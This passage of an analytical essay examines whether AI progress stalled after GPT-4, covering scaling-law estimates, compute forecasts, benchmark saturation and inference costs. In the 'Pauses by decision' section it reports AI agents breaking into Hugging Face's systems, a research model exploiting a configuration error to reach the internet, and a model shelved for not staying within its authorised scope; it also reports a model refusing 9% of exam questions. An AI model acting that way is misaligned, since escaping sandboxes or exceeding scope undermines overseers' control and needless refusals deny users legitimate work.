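The scaling formula gives a rough idea of what these increases should have bought. Nesov guessed that better methods had made pretraining about three times as efficient since GPT-4. A compute-optimal model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, would therefore have about nine times its effective compute. With the original fit, the share of the error above the floor that disappears is

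1 − 9^(−0.154) ≈ 29%

and for the 67-fold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 it is

1 − 67^(−0.154) ≈ 48%

The corrected fit gives 32% and 53%. With either fit, the formula predicts that the models of 2024 would be ahead of GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3.

The 48% is probably too low. GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of text it read, and Nesov estimates that a compute-optimal model would have needed only half the compute to predict text as well. GPT-4 was also rumoured to be a sparse model, and Nesov estimates that using only one weight in eight for each token has about the same effect as tripling the compute. Multiplying the 67-fold increase in raw compute by two and by three gives an increase of about 400 times in effective compute, enough to remove 60% of the error above the floor. Developers had also learned a lot about post-training between the two models. The improvement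 that set expectations for later models therefore didn't come only from a bigger budget, and correcting GPT-3's ratio of parameters to data was a gain that could be made only once.

Models trained on clusters of 100,000 H100s could test scaling more fairly. Nesov thought these clusters had recently produced base models (models that have only been pretrained) with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or up to 45 times GPT-4's effective compute if the threefold gain in efficiency had carried over. A 45-fold increase would remove about 44% of the error above the floor, close to the 48% for GPT-3 to GPT-4 when only raw compute is counted. It was unknown whether any of these models was compute-optimal.

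### Ruthenis's argument that GPT-4's level attracts every run

Around the turn of 2025, Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, put forward an argument that does not depend on anyone having used far more compute than GPT-4. It runs as follows:

1. Scaling laws describe what happens when the training method stays fixed. Nothing in them rules out a better method that lets a model match one ten times its size.
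2. Such methods exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 70B and Llama 3 70B were at least as good as the GPT-4 of early 2023, although he believed each had only about 70 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3.
3. A model the size of GPT-4, trained with these newer methods, should therefore be as good as a model ten times larger trained with the methods of early 2023. Ruthenis called this level "GPT-5".
4. Companies had already trained models of that size, including Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus. By all accounts, none was far ahead of GPT-4, so the step from GPT-4 to "GPT-5" must be much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
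5. Another tenfold increase in size should bring at most as much again, and probably less.

He concluded that every known way of improving models had plateaued, except the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Developers could keep making GPT-4's level of quality cheaper, but they could not exceed it.

Ruthenis considered a possible answer to this problem, that the small models were good only because they had learned from the outputs of larger ones. In that case, the new methods would do nothing for a model already at the frontier. But he thought the problem would remain, because if better methods can't advance the frontier, only larger pretraining runs can, and the rumours about Orion suggested that those were disappointing too.

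Ruthenis's further example was V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It reportedly cost $5.5 million to train and was roughly as good as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost $100 million. He asked readers to imagine spending two arbitrary and quite different sums on two training methods that turn money into intelligence at very different rates. If both models reached an intelligence of 120, it would be a strange coincidence, unless something about that level stopped them both. He listed other explanations, among them that DeepSeek had trained V3 on GPT-4's outputs, or had stopped work once V3 reached GPT-4's level. But a plateau would explain the pattern neatly, because every run would then end at the same level, whatever the method or budget.

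### What the replies got right

The argument's main weakness is its reliance on size as the measure of a model. Nesov pointed out in reply that many small models of 2024 were overtrained. He estimated that a developer can cut a compute-optimal model's active parameters by a factor of three without changing its prediction error by training it on ten times as much text. The smaller model looks more efficient and is cheaper to run, but it takes about three times as much compute to train. So a small model matching GPT-4 doesn't show that a large one trained in the same way would far exceed it. Better data and post-training also helped, but Nesov expected those gains to run out rather than grow with compute.

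He also thought that the price comparison was misleading, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on older chips, while DeepSeek trained V3 on newer ones at 8-bit precision. He estimated that with the same chips and precision, GPT-4 would have cost about three times as much as V3, rather than the roughly twenty times that the reported prices suggest. His compute estimates imply a slightly larger gap. He estimated that V3 used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-4's compute, and that a compute-optimal version would have needed only 3 × 10^24, or about a seventh.

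A difference of that size also matters less than Ruthenis's illustration implies, because intelligence grows in direct proportion to money under both of his methods. Under the scaling formula, twenty times the compute removes only about 37% of the error above the floor. Two runs with quite different budgets can easily produce models that users find hard to tell apart, even when neither is near a ceiling.

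Selection explains some of the remaining coincidence, because a company gets wide attention only once it catches up. DeepSeek had released weaker models before V3, and few people outside the field noticed them. As Nesov put it, if the earlier V2.5 had been as good as V3, everyone would have been talking about that one instead. Selection explains why there are no well-known models far below GPT-4's level, but it can't explain why there are none far above it, which must be due to the shortage of compute.

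One of Nesov's points supports Ruthenis's argument more than it weakens it. Nesov considered GPT-4o a better comparison for V3 than the original GPT-4, and guessed that GPT-4o had used about fifteen times as much compute as V3, after adjusting both for overtraining. If so, either DeepSeek's methods were much better than OpenAI's had been a year earlier, or additional compute was improving models surprisingly little. Nesov didn't choose between these explanations, because nobody had yet tried DeepSeek's methods with much more compute.

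Another participant doubted that anyone outside the companies could settle the question, because outsiders didn't know how much compute the latest models had used, how much more efficient training had become, or even how large the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been in effective compute. Weak progress after GPT-4 could have come from too little compute, too few improvements in method, or diminishing returns to both, and public information was consistent with all three. This seems the soundest of the replies, and it counts against confident claims on either side.

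In a reply, the blogger nostalgebraist questioned whether the larger models were disappointing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the word "unhobbling" for changes that let people use abilities a model already has, such as training it to follow instructions or operate a computer. He treated unhobbling as a second source of progress alongside pretraining, with the gains from each adding together. Nostalgebraist suggested that the two may depend on each other, so that each new generation of pretrained model needs new kinds of training to bring out its new abilities. For example, a model might be the first with enough ability to control a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Until somebody trains it to do that, users will judge it on short tasks that the last generation already did well and will see little difference.

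This would explain why companies reported weak returns from pretraining while they were investing in reasoning and computer use. But it is hard to refute, because someone can always claim that a disappointing model has abilities nobody has brought out yet. A developer could test the idea by applying the same new training to a smaller and a larger base model and comparing the results.

Later models have made Ruthenis's conclusion about the frontier out of date, but much of their improvement came from reinforcement learning, which his conclusion did not cover. A plateau in pretraining alone is harder to rule out. The most direct evidence against it is OpenAI's report, based on the company's own figures, that its models have kept getting better at predicting text since GPT-4.

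### Did pretraining stall?

In an early 2026 reply to Nesov, Ord estimated that pretraining was contributing roughly half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4. He called this "at least a temporary slump" that might be permanent. He did not dispute the scaling laws and wouldn't be surprised if the curve had no kink in it, but he thought companies were moving along the curve more slowly and gaining less by doing so. By his account, the compute for pretraining frontier models used to grow more than tenfold a year and was now growing less than threefold. Each further tenfold increase also brought less practical benefit, possibly because developers had already used all the books and had only marginal material such as Reddit comments left to add.

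His evidence was that almost three years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much compute. OpenAI had trained one model, GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's compute, and soon withdrew it. xAI had scaled up the most, and he judged its model to be only about the fifth best.

For the industry as a whole, the slowdown in compute looks smaller than Ord suggests. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Among the models that set records for training compute, it grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about fourfold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Part of Grok 4's compute went into reinforcement learning, so pretraining compute grew more slowly than that. Still, the near-standstill appears mainly in OpenAI's flagship models, which were the ones most people used. This helps explain why so many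 of them thought progress had stopped.

xAI's experience is weaker evidence of falling returns than it first appears. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model and yet was not markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5, but also that some observers blame xAI for lacking its rivals' improvements in method. The same article quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to an expensive run. If a company makes the bet too early, its model will disappoint even when compute is as valuable as ever.

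Nesov agreed that few models on sale had benefited from larger pretraining runs, but he denied that growth was slowing. By late 2024 there had been "essentially no pretraining scaling" in released models, he wrote, and 2025 felt fast because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning. He thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in late 2025, were the first models to use substantially more pretraining for greater ability and combine it with the latest reinforcement learning. Before then, developers had mostly used their extra compute to make models cheaper.

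He estimated from the hardware available at the time that these two models used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Neither company has confirmed this. If he is right, the extra compute alone would cut the error above the floor by 27% to 34%, still well short of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

OpenAI seems to have taken a different route. Nesov suspects that it built o3 and then GPT-5.1 on the base model behind GPT-4o, which would mean that about eighteen months of progress came from one pretraining run. This is a guess, but it would explain why Ord saw so little growth in OpenAI's compute while its models kept improving.

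By 2026 the largest training runs had clearly grown again after a slump in compute. If Nesov's guess for Mythos 5 is close, that model used about 62 times GPT-4's compute, almost the same multiple as between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* had predicted that its successor, GPT-6, would probably need more than either, and OpenAI has described Astra's training as its largest run, which fits that prediction. It remains unsettled whether each tenfold increase in compute improves models as much as it used to, because developers improved pretraining, reinforcement learning and data together and haven't published the comparisons that would separate their effects.

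### Slower growth after 2028

The next lull in scaling may come from money and construction times. Nesov expects budgets to level off around 2028. He put the cost of the clusters used to train Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 at $4 to 5 billion, and that of the training system OpenAI was due to have in 2026 at $22 to 35 billion. Cost was growing about sixfold every two years. At that pace, a training system would cost $150 billion in 2028, which he considered barely plausible, and $900 billion in 2030.

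His 2026 forecast is more detailed and tracks the electrical power a leading company could devote to pretraining. Compute for the largest model rises from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 6 × 10^27 in 2027 and 2 × 10^28 in 2028, about fifteenfold in two years. It then takes three years to grow another elevenfold, to 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. Most of that later growth comes in 2029, and compute grows less than threefold over the following two years.

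In this forecast, progress slows because training data is limited as well as because compute grows more slowly. Nesov assumes that a company has at most 200 trillion unique tokens to train on. The 2031 model would ideally be trained on fifteen times that, so its developer would have to repeat the data about four times and make the model larger than otherwise necessary. He expects the improvement from 2028 to 2031 to be about two-thirds as large as the improvement from 2026 to 2028, even though it takes a year longer. He adds that a new method could invalidate the forecast at any time.

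Epoch AI also expects slower growth, but because larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one or two years to build, and a cluster costing around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four or five. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Investors want to see how the last model sells before they pay for the next, so longer waits also delay their decisions. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year. That rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expects the longer waits to delay it until around 2035.

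The forecast covers a company's whole stock of chips, so Epoch said training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share. Companies can also build data centres faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus, which took 122 days. Companies are still planning large increases. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said 400,000 GPUs were due to come online for whatever follows Astra.

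### Pauses by decision

Companies can also slow scaling for reasons other than cost or returns. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face during a security test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it improved its safeguards. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the stricter security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that many other jobs would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to safer systems.

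A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, that it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models 11 days after the pause began.

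These two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. When training compute is growing fivefold a year, a delay of that length leaves a run with about 10% less compute than it would otherwise have had, which is far too small a difference for users to notice. The jobs that stayed paused for longer may have lost more, but OpenAI hasn't said how much.

Withholding a finished model has a much more visible effect. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A chart of the best model on sale would show no progress from that work, however much better the shelved model was.

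## What tests have measured since GPT-4

Gary Marcus's two graphs from April 2024 show scores on MMLU and the Connections word puzzle levelling off after GPT-4. The MMLU graph is weaker evidence of a plateau because models were already scoring around 85%. Marcus guessed that faulty questions might limit the practical maximum score to 95%. He suspected that models hadn't reached the maximum, but the graph couldn't confirm this.

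### Why a high score hides progress

If each new model multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7 and the oldest model scores 50%, its successors will score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, even though each model improves by the same factor. Errors in the answer key make scores level off even sooner. Scores would look much the same if models had stopped improving. To tell the difference, someone has to give the same models a harder test, on which they score near the middle of the range.

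Connections was a test of that kind, and later measurements support Marcus's conclusion that GPT-4 Turbo was a small step. In an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI puts the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 only 1.4 points above the original GPT-4, which was 13 points above the GPT-3.5 Turbo of mid-2023. But Marcus's graphs covered only the thirteen months after GPT-4, too short a time to show whether models had reached a limit or progress had only paused.

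### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the limits of any single test by estimating how hard each test is. It gives every model one number for capability and every test two numbers, one for difficulty and one for slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score then follows an S-curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

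If some models have taken both an easy test and a medium one, and others have taken both the medium test and a hard one, a statistical fit can place all three tests on the same scale. Old and new models can then be compared even if they have taken no test in common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this as stitching together nearly 40 tests.

Epoch AI requires at least four test results for each model. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In theory, a ten-point gain means the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch refits all the numbers whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly without anyone retesting it. GPT-4, for example, scored 125.8 in an earlier edition and 126.2 in the one used here. The table gives the best model at several dates. Epoch's figure for GPT-6 Astra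 comes from a separate page.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by Epoch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by Epoch |
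| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

(OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, and it scored slightly higher, at 136.6.)

### The flat stretch and how it ended

The best score rose about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 16 points a year from o1-preview to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's own estimate, made before Astra came out, is 14 points a year since September 2024.

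These rates depend on where the periods begin and end. The best score rose by almost 6 points in the twelve weeks between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, a jump that neither rate includes. Adding it to the early period doubles the early rate to about 6 points a year. The rate up to June 2024 also depends on GPT-4's uncertain score, and ranges from about 7 points a year if that score is at the bottom of its interval to zero if it is at the top. Still, all of these early rates are less than half the later one.

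So people who saw little progress in 2023 were right. Almost a year passed before any model edged past GPT-4, the longest any model has led the index, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A ceiling would have produced this flat stretch, but so would the small increases in training compute that developers were making at the time. The later rise rules out a ceiling anywhere near GPT-4's level.

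It's less clear what ended the flat stretch. Epoch AI finds that growth sped up by 90% in about April 2024, and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But the first of those models came out five months after that. Models without reasoning training were also improving faster. Their best score rose from 130 in June 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a rate of 11 points a year. Reasoning models probably account for most of the acceleration, but not all of it.

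The index also helps explain why GPT-5 disappointed people. The model scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

By late November 2026, the best score had reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page comparing that model with its rivals. Some of the increase since September comes from refitting, which raised the scores of several older models by a point or two.

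### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete take human experts. It times experts on each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours, though the model itself may need much less time. Its 80% horizon is shorter, which matters to anyone who needs reliable work.

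In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase between models released 29 months apart. Some of that increase comes from new tasks that METR (2026) added that month. With the revision, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the improvement look 2.4 to 3.6 times larger. On the old tasks, the increase would have been roughly 17- to 26-fold, still far too large for a plateau.

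The trend also became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the new figures, calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can't keep expanding so fast. The new doubling time was within the margin of error of the old one, but METR warned against reading much into this, because the margin allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two sets overlap substantially.

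Epoch's index gives a similar rate. When Epoch launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR horizon. At 16 points a year, horizons would double just over three times a year, which is about ninefold growth. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because Epoch derived the conversion from many of the same models.

METR is now running out of tasks that are hard enough. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so when it evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours. As models fail fewer tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends less on the data and more on how the analyst fits the curve. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. GPT-5's horizon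 of 214 minutes was calculated before the correction.

METR's chart could therefore flatten from here on simply because the tasks had become too easy. METR has also begun to look at developers' internal evidence. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, as summarised by Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. This is a subjective judgement about one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

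### From near zero to full marks

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The Decoder reported that by early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, including four that no model had solved before. Epoch then found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the June issue of its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the release of a corrected version. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems.

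Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the old Tier 4 and 32% on the new one, and most of the difference probably comes from removing faulty problems. But scores on the corrected version alone still rose very fast. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists scores of 5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 27% for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By November, the best score was 100%.

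Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 are 83 points apart on this test but only about 12 apart on Epoch's index, which rose at its usual rate over those months. The test's scores happened to be most sensitive to improvement in the range of ability the models were passing through. A jump like this is no better a guide to the overall rate of progress than the plateau in MMLU scores.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a game-like environment it has never seen, with no instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Human testers solve essentially all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up.

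The difference arises because the standard set-up discards the model's internal reasoning after every move, while a set-up built around OpenAI's own software keeps it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers can't use that software. The standard set-up's 62.7% is the fairer measure of progress, and it is still an enormous rise in six months. But if discarding its reasoning lowers Astra's score by 37 points, doing so may also have been partly responsible for the near-zero scores in March.

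The foundation points out that its environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of the world, so the 99.9% also doesn't mean that models can now learn any new task. In July, Epoch introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated attempts, and reported that they struggled to learn from experience.

Other choices by testers and developers can change scores just as much. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index at its lowest reasoning setting and 57 at its highest. Safety rules can also affect scores. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, and an older Anthropic model could answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the older model's answers counted, but much lower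 when testers marked refusals as failures.

### Tests that no longer separate models

The table compares GPT-5.2 with the best score any model had achieved by late November 2026, using Epoch's figures.

| Test | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 83% |
| Chess puzzles | 48% | 83% |
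| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 37% | 94% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version | 32% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 didn't lead on every test, so the table somewhat overstates the year's progress. On GPQA Diamond, the previous leader had already scored at least 93%. Someone who followed only that test would have seen a plateau, even though Tier 4 scores tripled that year.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this is. They call a test saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone can expect. They call it stagnated when the scores are close together but not near a maximum, which may mean that the models have hit a limit that a new method could overcome. Marcus needed this distinction for MMLU, but Akhtar and colleagues admit that it is often hard to draw.

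Their measure doesn't draw it. They divide the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the gap's expected random error, which gives a ratio R, and then calculate

saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five models have similar scores, whether those scores are around 95% or 30%. By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests examined were saturated, and older tests were saturated more often than newer ones.

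That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, it uses the square root of that number, so a 500-question test counts as if it had about 22. If the best model on such a test scores 81% and the fifth best 74%, the formula gives 0.73, which the paper classes as high saturation. Using all 500 questions gives a result below 0.001, which is classed as very low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for all 60 tests, only 18% stayed in the same class, although the ranking of tests hardly changed. The evidence that older tests saturate more often is therefore sounder than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

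The same study found that tests put together by experts stayed useful longer, while keeping the questions private made no clear difference. If leaked answers were the main reason scores rise, we would expect private tests to last longer, but only 4 of the 60 tests were private, too few to support a conclusion.

SWE-bench Verified had stopped separating the best models by the time Amin (2026) compared them in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*. The top five models on that test were within 1.3 points of each other, but their GPQA Diamond scores were spread over 9.1 points. Most of these scores came from the developers themselves. The paper also proposes a speculative theory based on the physics of phase transitions, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. GPQA Diamond has since become nearly saturated too.

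### The faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real problems in open-source software a model can fix, using automated tests to check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that some of the benchmark's problems were in frontier models' training data, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

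These figures suggest that the test itself keeps scores below 100%. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct fix and the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best score on Epoch's list is 83%. The top models in Amin's comparison probably scored close together, at around 80%, partly because there were so few points left to gain.

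A model that remembers the original programmers' fix from leaked answers can pass a test that would reject any other correct fix, so a score above 84% might reflect memory more than skill. Test conditions also affect scores. OpenAI reported 80% for GPT-5.2, while Epoch lists 74%.

### What the scores leave out

Hoel and Wyeth both suspected developers of training their models to do well on tests. Epoch says its index may overestimate some models for this reason, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, train for tests more aggressively. The ARC Prize Foundation, concerned about leaks, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms would have let the company keep the private questions.

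Leaked questions can't explain all of the gains in test scores. ARC-AGI-3 uses environments that models haven't seen before, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on it than earlier models, even under the standard conditions. But a developer can still train a model on similar games, so keeping questions private protects against memorised answers better than against this kind of practice.

A stronger argument for the sceptics is that the tests cover only some kinds of work. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and most of the tests above use such tasks. Epoch's index requires scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out rankings in which people vote for the better of two answers. The index may therefore measure progress in mathematics, programming and science quite accurately but provide little evidence about whether models write better letters or give wiser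 advice.

Evidence on that kind of work comes mostly from developers. OpenAI's GDPval tests knowledge work from 44 professions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5 scored 38.8% and that GPT-5.2, four months later, scored 70.9%. If those figures are right, the gains extended well beyond mathematics and code. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that the model scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a harder version of GDPval, and that its documents "read less like AI". It also says that Sol, a smaller companion model, beats GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, a new OpenAI test of everyday tasks.

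OpenAI has an interest in these results, and its comparisons aren't always like for like. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that a claimed lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, is based on comparing a score from all 122 tasks with one from 113.

### What people notice

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, an independent study by Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), 47 people rated ten models' answers to the same 62 questions without knowing which model had written each answer. The questions ranged from mathematics and coding to conversation and professional knowledge. The ratings of eight models, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, were statistically indistinguishable. Epoch's index puts OpenAI's best models of 2025 well above that year's Llama models, so this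 result seems to support the complaint that higher scores make no difference to users.

The other two models, Claude and Gemini, did much better, which is evidence against a ceiling shared by all developers. Participants judged only how closely each answer matched one reference answer written in advance, so a good answer that took a different approach could get a low mark. The eight models scored lower than they would have with random ratings, which suggests that the method undervalued acceptable answers. The study also compared models with each other at one time, not with their predecessors. A proper test of the plateau claim would give people everyday questions with unlabelled answers from GPT-4 and a current model, and ask which answer they would rather use.

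Even a real improvement can be too small for one person to notice. OpenAI tested its models on anonymised requests from ChatGPT users, with other AI models checking the answers. The share of answers with at least one error fell from 8.8% with GPT-5.1 to 6.2% with GPT-5.2. That is a 30% reduction, but only about one fewer faulty answer in every 38 answers. By the usual statistical standards, a user would have to check about 1,600 answers from each model to detect the difference reliably. The same gain can be worth a lot to a company that handles millions of requests.

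Many users may also be judging a weaker model than the one at the top of the index. In spring 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and, twelve days later, a faster version called GPT-5.5 Instant. Epoch puts GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and Instant at 143.6. Instant's score is about the level of the best models more than a year earlier. Someone who used only Instant would have had a much better model than GPT-4, but would have seen little of the progress at the frontier since early 2025.

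## What a query costs and how that limits model size

Companies sell faster, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 Instant because every answer uses time on expensive chips, and a larger model uses more. This limits how large a model a company can offer to millions of people, even if it can afford to train a bigger one. After GPT-4, the cost of answering pushed developers towards smaller models. It also explains much of what happened to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025.

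### From prompt to answer

A model reads the prompt quickly because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. It then writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Writing uses the chip much less efficiently than reading, which helps explain why companies charge more for output tokens than input tokens.

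Each stage takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight the model uses, compared with 6 in training.

While the model is writing, its weights also have to travel from the chip's memory to its processors for every token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a short query to a model that fits on one chip and uses all its weights:

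time per token = the larger of p·N/B and 2·N·b/C

N is the number of parameters, and p is the number of bytes used to store each one. B is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, and C is its speed in FLOP per second. The batch size, b, is the number of users whose answers the chip is generating at once. The first term is the time the chip takes to read the parameters from memory, and the second is the time it takes to do the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

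Take Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on one of Nvidia's H100 chips, with two bytes per parameter. The chip reads about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so moving the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the processors are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. But once the weights have arrived, the chip can use them for other people's tokens at almost no extra cost. The two times become equal at

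b* = p·C/(2·B)

which is about 300 users. Up to that number, each extra user makes everyone's tokens cheaper without making them slower. Beyond it, answers slow down and the cost stops falling.

Sparse models need even more simultaneous users to run efficiently. A model that uses one weight in eight for each token will use different weights for different users, so with a large batch the chip has to read nearly all of them. The time spent moving weights then depends on the total number of parameters, while the time spent on arithmetic depends only on the active ones. The two times are equal at a batch size roughly eight times what a dense model would need, or 2,400 users. A company with a lot of traffic can therefore run a sparse model much more cheaply per query than a company with few customers.

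Users share the model's weights, but the chip has to read each user's stored context separately. This context consists of intermediate results for every token so far, which the system keeps to avoid repeating work. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimates that it takes up 2 GB for a GPT-3 user with a conversation of about 2,000 tokens, or 512 GB for 256 users, compared with 350 GB for the weights. The 2 GB estimate is probably too low, because the standard formula with GPT-3's published dimensions gives almost 10 GB. Newer designs store far less, but reading the context can still be the bottleneck. *SparQ Attention* (2023) calculates that, even with large batches, models do between 7 and 100 operations for each number they move, depending on the design and the length of the context, while the hardware can do more than 200 in the time it takes to move one number.

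### A floor for the price of a million tokens

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 FLOP a second, uses 30% of that capacity for useful work and costs $2 an hour. In an hour it does 1.08 × 10^18 useful operations, so a dollar buys 5.4 × 10^17. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10^17 FLOP to process a million tokens, which costs about $0.74. A model with a trillion active parameters costs about $3.70 for the same number of tokens.

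The rental price is realistic, since Epoch AI uses a range of $1.50 to $3 for an hour on an H100. The 30% is harder to achieve, and the cost is inversely proportional to it, as the table shows.

| Active parameters | 30% used | 10% used | 1% used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | $0.26 | $0.78 | $7.80 |
| 200 billion | $0.74 | $2.20 | $22 |
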